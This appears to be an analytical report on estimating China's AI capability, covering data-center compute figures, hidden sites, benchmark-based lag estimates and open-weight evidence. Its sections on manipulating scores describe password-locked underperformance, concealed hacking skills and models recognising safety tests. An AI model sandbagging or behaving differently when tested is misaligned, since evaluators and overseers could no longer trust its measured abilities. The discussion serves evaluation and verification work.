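Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that, as of August 2026, the site has 170 MW of IT power and Huawei Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That computing capacity would be 4 to 5 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the total inside China at the end of 2025.

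| Site | IT power | Compute (H100e) | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW | About 1.1 million | 0.8 kW |

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's ranking from that month. The table's power figure for Colossus 2 comes from that ranking, and its compute figure assumes that the site has only GB200 servers. On these figures, Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only about 7 percent of its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, which would put Horinger at about 6 percent of its compute.

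An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and assumed it was as efficient as Omaha would estimate its compute at about 143,000 H100e, which is 76 percent too high. Comparing the two countries' data centers in megawatts will likewise tend to overstate China's compute as long as Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

The difference between the sites is partly due to age. Omaha's three buildings have 79 MW each, but the newer ones have more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100e for the first, which opened in 2024, 48,000 for the second, and 111,000 for the third, which probably opened in June 2026. The first building needs 2.0 kW per H100e, almost as much as Horinger. Epoch AI projects that a fourth building, which Google had not started by May 2026, will have about 300,000 H100e, also with 79 MW.

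Power is more useful for setting a maximum on a site's compute, based on its IT power and the most efficient chips its owner could have obtained. If Huawei had somehow filled Horinger with GB200 servers, the site would have about 204,000 H100 equivalents, and it could not have a million without a breakthrough in chip efficiency.

### Announced, built and running

Companies and officials often announce the capacity a site will have when it is complete, which may be years away. Horinger has buildings at every stage of construction.

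| Stage | Buildings at Horinger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plans | As many as 50 | One unconfirmed report |
| Under construction in August 2026 | Building 6 | Satellite images |
| Complete, expected to open in late December | Building 2 | Satellite images; a local government notice |
| Running | Buildings 1, 4 and 5 | Signs of activity in satellite images |

Activity at a data center shows up in small details of satellite images. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored smudges in the image. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapor above the towers of Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. The weather is unlikely to explain the difference, because both observations came from the same day. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

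A data center with its cooling fans running may still be partly empty. Epoch AI therefore reduces its estimates for Horinger to 76 percent of capacity, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If all of Huawei's racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000.

Thermal images can show more directly which parts of a site are working. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covered 3.5 meters. Working chillers and transformers appeared warmer than idle ones. This is the company's account of its own product, and its announcement did not compare the image with the mine's electricity records. A bitcoin mine and an AI data center of the same power also give off about the same heat, so it is hard to tell them apart by heat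 alone.

Ordinary images can expose some false claims about construction. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished on April 3 and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

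National counts often combine sites at different stages. The much-repeated figure of more than 250 Chinese AI data centers comes from *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint study by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP. The study took the number from an institute affiliated with the Chinese government. Its summary describes these as data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024, but a later passage implies that construction had at least begun on all of them. Strider itself could identify only 207, with 101 announced and 106 operational. A site counted as operational if any part of it was running.

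Most of the 106 operational sites are small. Strider found capacity figures for 94 of them, totaling about 350 exaflops. If these are 16-bit operations, the 94 sites have about 354,000 H100e, or 3,800 each on average. Fewer than five sites the size of Horinger would match their combined capacity. The 350 exaflops may be too high, because Strider used the full planned capacity of sites that were only partly open. Its headline total of 750 exaflops also includes sites that had only been announced.

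Such totals can be inflated even if nobody means to deceive foreigners. Beijing encourages local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand and to subsidize construction, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. A city can therefore end up with a half-empty data center, and officials can report its full capacity as an achievement. Many sites in western China mainly do general computing and storage.

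Faking a working data center would be expensive, unlike announcing one, which costs almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to computers and $12 billion to land, buildings, power and cooling. A convincing imitation of Horinger without any chips would therefore cost about $2 billion. To make it look active in thermal images, the owner would also have to run heaters, which would use about $90 million of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

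### How many Chinese sites analysts have found

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* reports that the organization's database started with 13 American sites in November 2025 and had grown to 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia by August 2026. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Very little of the covered compute is Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps the same data, shows 86 sites, three of them in China.

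Epoch AI depends on news reports, company statements and permits to learn where to look for data centers. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding them from scratch. Many American local governments put their permits online, but outside the United States such records are often harder to find or don't exist, so analysts get fewer leads and have less to check their images against. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its database more balanced.

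Older data are also incomplete. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) attributed 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Federal Reserve economists used Epoch AI data to chart planned capacity through 2030 but left out China because there was too little information about its projects. Reading China's absence from the chart as a lack of plans would be a serious mistake.

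More than half of the world's AI compute is at sites that the main public database doesn't cover. Most of these sites are probably not secret, but a secret site would be missing from the database too.

### Could a rival hide one?

The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper concludes that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody tries to hide them.

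| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible outside | Data centers worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis. A perfect score on a small sample is also limited evidence, because a program that misses one large site in ten would still find 20 out of 20 about 12 percent of the time.

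They judge that hiding a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult, but that analysts can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They give no probability of detecting a site that a government deliberately hides, so analysts can't say how reassuring it would be to search China and find nothing.

A government could divide the chips among many small sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100e each would all be below 10 MW, but they would need twenty sets of technicians and guards, and any one site could reveal the project. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, analysts would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Small sites can serve users fairly easily, but training one model across them requires either very fast links between the sites or training methods that need less communication.

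Putting a data center in an existing industrial building avoids construction on open land, the most conspicuous stage. Smelters, paper mills, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines already draw large, steady amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of up to 500 MW. A 100 MW load at a smelter would not look strange to the power company. But the owner would give up the factory's output, and analysts might notice new cooling equipment or an end to ore deliveries.

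An underground site hides the building and most of the cooling equipment, but the excavation is long and expensive. Trucks and heaps of earth are visible during the work, and the finished site still has to release heat outside. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that analysts who notice the digging may still not be able to tell a data center from another underground project. They estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers' reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to power a hidden site without connecting it to the grid.

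The seabed is a less likely hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that power and cooling would be manageable there but repairs would not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug and clean parts by hand. The need for repairs also makes secrecy harder on land, because any large training site needs technicians who come and go, and who may talk.

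Chips can be traced before they reach a building. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster anywhere. Better tracing would require cooperation, because a government can photograph a rival's territory by satellite without permission but can't inspect the rival's buildings or read its power companies' records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that would include inspections and audits of chip suppliers, partly to make covert projects harder to hide. No such agreement is in force between the United States and China.

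Efficient chips are easier to hide from satellites because they need less cooling equipment. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei chips with the compute of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would need about 210 MW, while GB200 servers with the same compute would need about 84 MW. Smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore be a better choice than Huawei's for a large hidden site in China. A site of this size would need only 15 to 22 percent of the compute that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate has been smuggled.

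## Benchmark scores as a measure of the gap between countries

Chips and data centers show what a country could build, but not how good its best model is. To find that out, analysts compare the model's test scores with those of rival models, and often state the gap in months. In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own report, though the test scores in that report suggested about two.

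### The tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so a developer can't train a model on them. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other, the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
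|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
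| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro was close in mathematics and science to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, but far behind it in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, always by a small margin, yet its overall rating is 199 points lower.

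### From scores to odds

The rating comes from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. It treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In this case, the results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the abstract puzzles alone.

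The odds of success are the probability of solving a task divided by the probability of failing it, and the formula makes them equal to e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability. The published ratings stretch this difference onto a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds on any given task are higher by a factor of

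3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described 400 points on the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds. By that rule, 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16 and 460 points by about 14. The difference is due only to rounding.

What a factor of 12.5 means in percentages depends on how hard the task is.

| Chance that V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
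|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

A benchmark that has become too easy can make a large difference in ability between two models look small, because both score almost the same on easy tasks.

The factor of 12.5 is also larger than one might expect from the overall scores. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent, so their odds of success differ by a factor of only 4.5. This can happen when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved 90 percent of the easy half of a test and 2 percent of the hard half, it would score 46 percent overall. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would score only about 60 percent, because V4 Pro already solves most of the easy half and GPT-5.5 would still fail most of the hard half.

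The formula gives each model a single ability, although V4 Pro is evidently better at mathematics than at hacking. It is also fitted to only 35 models, which is few compared with the number of students who sit an exam. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 sets of conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that some common ways of fitting such formulas rank models unreliably when the models are few or unevenly spread in ability. The stated margin of error of 28 points either way for V4 Pro's rating may therefore be too small.

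### From odds to months

CAISI converts a rating into a lag by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also plots each country's record-setting models by release date and fits a straight line to each set. The horizontal distance between the lines, which represents the typical lag, is also about eight months.

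If GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level, these figures imply that the American frontier rose by around 460 points in under nine months, or a little over 50 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's rating equals only about half a month, so statistical error can't explain why other estimates differ from this one by several months.

This is partly because analysts count the months differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the best American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The count therefore starts when American models moved past a level, rather than when they first reached it.

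Different ways of measuring the gap can give very different results when progress is uneven. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and no American model did noticeably better until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on November 18. A Chinese model that matched GPT-5 on April 23, 2026, the day V4 Pro appeared, would be eight and a half months behind if the gap is counted from GPT-5's release, but about five months behind under Epoch AI's rule.

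The measured lag also depends on the date. It grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model comes out, so a figure from the day of a Chinese launch will tend to be lower than an average over the whole year.

All these methods measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. An analyst can also estimate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated both lags for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, counting backward. But the trend in Chinese models suggested that they would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months. The forward figure is a forecast and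 less certain, but it is closer to what a government wants to know, which is how long its lead will last.

### Different tests, different gaps

DeepSeek's report and the American evaluation measured partly different skills. By CAISI's reading, the tests that DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. DeepSeek wrote that the model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so this admission is stronger evidence than a claim of parity would be. Council on Foreign Relations analysts considered it broadly consistent with the usual estimate of seven months, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted.

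Kimi K3's scores show even more clearly how much the result depends on which skills are tested. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. K3 also came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and scaling01 calculated from that index that it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Everyday office and coding tasks make up more than half of the index. None of Moonshot's 35 tests covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and they included little advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

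The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) tested K3's hacking skills together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41.

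The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so even a full success is weak evidence of how a model would perform against well-guarded systems.

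This large gap in scores corresponds to a fairly short gap in time. K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI had found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. K3 was therefore probably no more than about five months behind in hacking, but American models had improved so quickly in those months that the leading ones were far more likely to succeed at a given attack. The estimate is rough because K3's overall hacking rating depends on ExploitBench alone. The British institute estimates that China lags by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills.

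### Small percentages

Some widely quoted gaps are percentages of a score. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American model, Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0, by only 2.7 percent in March. That lead was 39 points on Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Arena rates models with the Elo system from chess. A lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, not counting ties. In May 2023, the lead was more than 300 points, or at least 85 wins in 100. The narrowing is real, but the 2.7 percent figure is meaningless by itself because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent even though the models hadn't changed. Votes also measure what users like. Most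 users don't ask for a working attack on Chrome, and they may not be able to tell which of two answers to a hard mathematics problem is correct.

Bloomberg Intelligence publishes a similar series, which put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had fallen to about 3 percent, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state-owned newspaper, but the figures come from an American firm. A fall from 9 percent to 3 need not mean that the lag in months shrank by two-thirds, because scores bunch together once models can answer most of a benchmark's hard questions.

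| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dola-Seed 2.0, March 2026 | Users' votes | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | American government tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Developer's own judgment | 3 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | American government tests, all fields | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | American government tests, hacking only | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
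| Kimi K3, July | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Best Chinese models, autumn | Bloomberg Intelligence series | About 3% |

Most estimates for 2026 that use a broad range of hard tasks put the lag between four and eight months. The shortest lags come from tests chosen by developers and from indexes of everyday work. These shorter figures may be the right ones for judging whether a customer would notice the difference, but the longer ones are better for hacking or research. According to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a 2026 CNAS report gave a range of 3 to 12 months, which is wide enough to include nearly all of these results.

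News reports that autumn gave conflicting signs about the gap. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that it had narrowed from two or three years to two or three months. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Z.ai was late with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expected to release major models every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it lost all access to computing power abroad. A day later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentioned a possible lag of up to nine months, which is a prediction rather than a test result. If American companies keep improving their models while a Chinese laboratory takes six months longer to release its next one, its lag can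 grow by as much as six months before that release.

### Objections to the government's figure

The Decoder wrote that CAISI, the American testing center, probably has a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap where CAISI's chart showed a widening one. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export controls look more successful if the gap is large. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in its press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

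The center's later reports, however, contain findings that a simple bias would not produce. The center found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and in July it said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also lowered its estimate of the lag from eight months to six.

Some critics object that outsiders can't check private tests. CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench when it released the V4 Pro results, so readers had to trust that the tasks were fair and the scoring correct. Any held-out test has this drawback, because publishing the questions would let developers train on them. CAISI's main reply is that it settled on its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. This rules out picking tests because the Chinese model failed them, but not choosing fields in which American models were already known to be strong.

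The set of benchmarks also changed between reports. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly, was not among the 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's rating in July, and ExploitBench was new. On the eight tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles, where it scored 39 percent and V4 Pro scored 32. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and had matched V4 Pro to one from August. The change of tests may therefore explain some of the two-month fall in the lag.

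Another objection is that a tester may underestimate a foreign model by setting it up poorly. A model's score depends on its instructions, the software tools around it and how much text it may produce. For GLM-5.2, the center used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Suppose a mathematics score falls from 97 percent to 90. The odds of a correct answer then fall from about 32:1 to 9:1. If all the questions are equally hard, that is a drop of around 220 points, or about four months of progress in that field. Averaging over several fields would reduce the effect, but a careless setup could still shift the result noticeably.

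CAISI followed the developers' recommended settings, gave every model the same budget on each multi-step test, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. The match shows that CAISI had installed the model correctly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the match doesn't show whether the general-purpose tools CAISI used for hacking and programming suited V4 Pro as well as they suited American models. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, tools and budgets. Equal budgets also don't account for price, since a user who pays less per token can afford to let the model work longer or try again.

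In the July tests, the center ran the American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is reasonable for measuring what a country's developers can build, but ordinary customers get less capable versions. The comparison therefore overstates the gap between what American and Chinese customers can use.

### Inflating a score

Training a model on a benchmark's questions, which researchers call contamination, raises its score without making it more capable. It can happen by accident, because published questions spread across the web and end up in training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test on its own, but has seen the answers to one question in five. It gets those right and 60 percent of the rest, for a score of 68 percent. If the questions are equally hard, the increase equals about 60 Elo points, or roughly one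 month of progress.

A held-out test prevents this, and a model that does well on public tests but badly on a similar held-out one deserves suspicion. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44 percent on the held-out PortBench, a much larger drop than that of Opus 4.6, which scored 79 and 60 percent. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

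These drops are weak evidence of contamination, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73 percent to 41, nearly the same drop as V4 Pro's. Unless both companies trained on SWE-Bench's answers to the same degree, it is more likely that PortBench is harder and separates strong models more sharply from weaker ones. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The gap between DeepSeek's results and the government's therefore seems to depend more on which skills were tested than on whether the questions were secret. To isolate contamination, a tester would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

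Choosing favorable tests is simpler than cheating on them and may involve no dishonesty. A model that is as good as its rival overall might beat it on 20 of 40 benchmarks, and its developer could publish only those 20 results. Keeping the test questions private would not help, but using a fixed list of tests does, because the developer no longer decides which results readers see.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test's without seeing its questions. If a company trains its model heavily on rewriting programs, the model's PortBench score will rise. The model will have improved at this work, but the score will overstate its ability in other areas. Testers can guard against this by varying the tasks and adding new kinds.

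The developer of a model available only over the internet could give testers a better version than customers get, and would receive any private test questions sent to its servers. The American testers of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 avoided both problems by running the published weights on cloud servers they controlled.

| Manipulation | Effect on score | Would held-out questions reveal it? | Other safeguard |
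|---|---|---|---|
| Training on published questions | Higher | Yes | New questions of the same kind |
| Reporting only favorable tests | Higher | No | List of tests fixed in advance |
| Practicing on similar tasks | Higher | No, if the tasks are of the same kind | Varied and unfamiliar tasks |
| Giving testers a special version | Higher or lower | No | Running published weights |
| Submitting a weaker model | Lower | No | Evidence from outside the test |
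| Training a model to underperform | Lower | No | Retraining the model, if its weights are available |

### Lowering a score

A developer can make a model look weak more easily than it can make one look strong. It can hold back its best model, or train a model to fail certain tasks unless the user gives a secret password. Such a model would fail private questions as well as public ones. A good score on a held-out test is therefore hard-to-fake evidence of a skill, but a bad score is weak evidence that the country lacks it.

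A company whose models underperformed at everything would lose customers, and Chinese developers compete hard for users. Underperforming only at hacking would lose it far fewer, and hacking is also the skill that a government has most reason to conceal. K3's excellent coding and lack of complete attacks on Chrome fit such concealment, but they fit innocent explanations at least as well. Moonshot may have trained the model less on hacking. K3 also showed enough skill to take over a simulated company network once, which a developer hiding such skills would probably have hidden too.

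Models may also behave differently in tests without any instruction from their developers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never detecting that they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as American models. In one case, V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional. This research covered only safety tests, and detecting a test is not the same as deliberately failing it, though a model that detects one could have the information it needs to do so. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

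Open weights let testers look for hidden skills by training the model briefly on a few solved hacking tasks and then testing it on others. A model that lacks the skill should improve slowly, while one that already has it may improve abruptly. CAISI didn't remove any model's built-in refusals before testing, so its scores may understate what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2. Refusals probably made little difference to the hacking results, though, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-writing tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards.

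## What published models reveal and what they leave out

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test those models thoroughly. A published model is the most direct evidence of a country's AI capability, but its developer may have a better, unreleased one.

### A release as a minimum

A release proves that at least one organization in the country has a model as good as the one released.

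A company could publish a model without being able to make one, by slightly altering someone else's open-weight model and presenting it as its own. Testers can often detect this by comparing the two models' weights, because brief retraining changes most of them very little.

Releasing a model's weights also raises the minimum AI capability available to every other country. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and uploaded its weights on July 27. From then on, anyone with suitable chips could run K3, including the US government. Only the ability to make K3 was particular to China, and the weights contain much less evidence about that ability.

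### What the weights show

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) uses "open" for releases ranging from the weights alone to the weights, code and training data. Full disclosure is uncommon, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, so outsiders usually have the finished model but not the materials used to make it.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it from the weights? |
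|---|---|
| How many weights does the model have? | Yes, by counting them |
| How many does it use for each token? | Yes, from its architecture |
| What can it do? | Yes, by running it |
| Does it have hidden skills? | Partly, by retraining it |
| Did its developer train it on another model's outputs? | Only hints |
| How much text did its developer train it on? | No |
| Which chips did its developer use, and at what cost? | No |

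Most large models now divide their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. The weights in use are called active weights. A model can have well over a trillion weights but only tens of billions of active ones, so it takes far less compute to train and run than its total size suggests.

### Estimating the training computation

Analysts estimate how much calculation went into a model with a simple formula:

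training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights to improve the prediction takes about twice as many, or four.

The formula gave about 10²⁵ operations for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, based on 48 billion active weights and the 35 trillion training tokens Meituan reported.

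Outsiders who have a model's weights can check the parameter count in this calculation but not the number of training tokens. If Meituan had actually used 70 trillion tokens, the total would double, but the file would be the same size. LongCat's test scores provide only a loose check on the token count, because better training data can make up for a smaller amount of it.

The formula also covers only the main stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating a token takes two operations per active weight, and learning from it takes six more. If LongCat had generated five trillion tokens and learned from all of them, the total would rise by 19 percent. Experiments and failed runs would add more, and they can't be detected from the finished weights.

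### DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million

The best-known account of a training run by a model's developer is DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. According to the report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many readers took this figure as the cost of building a frontier model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

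The figures are consistent with one another. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Each chip would have averaged about 343 trillion operations a second, or 35 percent of its peak 16-bit speed and 17 percent of its peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and engineers can plausibly reach either percentage. But the check would not detect that a developer had understated the tokens and the chip-hours by the same proportion.

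DeepSeek stated that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and chip purchases. At $35,000 per chip, a typical price for H100s in complete servers, the cluster alone would have cost about $72 million.

SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's own, smaller figure, which covers a single training run. DeepSeek's figure is the better starting point for estimating what it would cost a rival to repeat the run, but the $1.6 billion estimate is much closer to the cost of building an organization that can invent such a model.

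The more serious disagreement is about which chips DeepSeek had. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. In 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that restricted American chips had helped to build DeepSeek, according to The Cipher Brief. V3's weights don't show which chips were used, since an H800 and a banned H100 could have produced the same weights. DeepSeek had reasons to understate its computing, and ChinaTalk assumed it had done so when it raised the chip-hours by half, an adjustment based on judgment rather than measurement.

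### What American companies held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but because the model was so good at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organizations to help them secure their software. On June 9 the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. A Chinese analyst who looked only at generally available models would have missed this level of capability for about two months.

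The analyst's error could have been larger than two months for hacking skills. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Extrapolating from earlier models would therefore have underestimated its skill at exploiting flaws by about seven months. Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview only because Anthropic had announced it.

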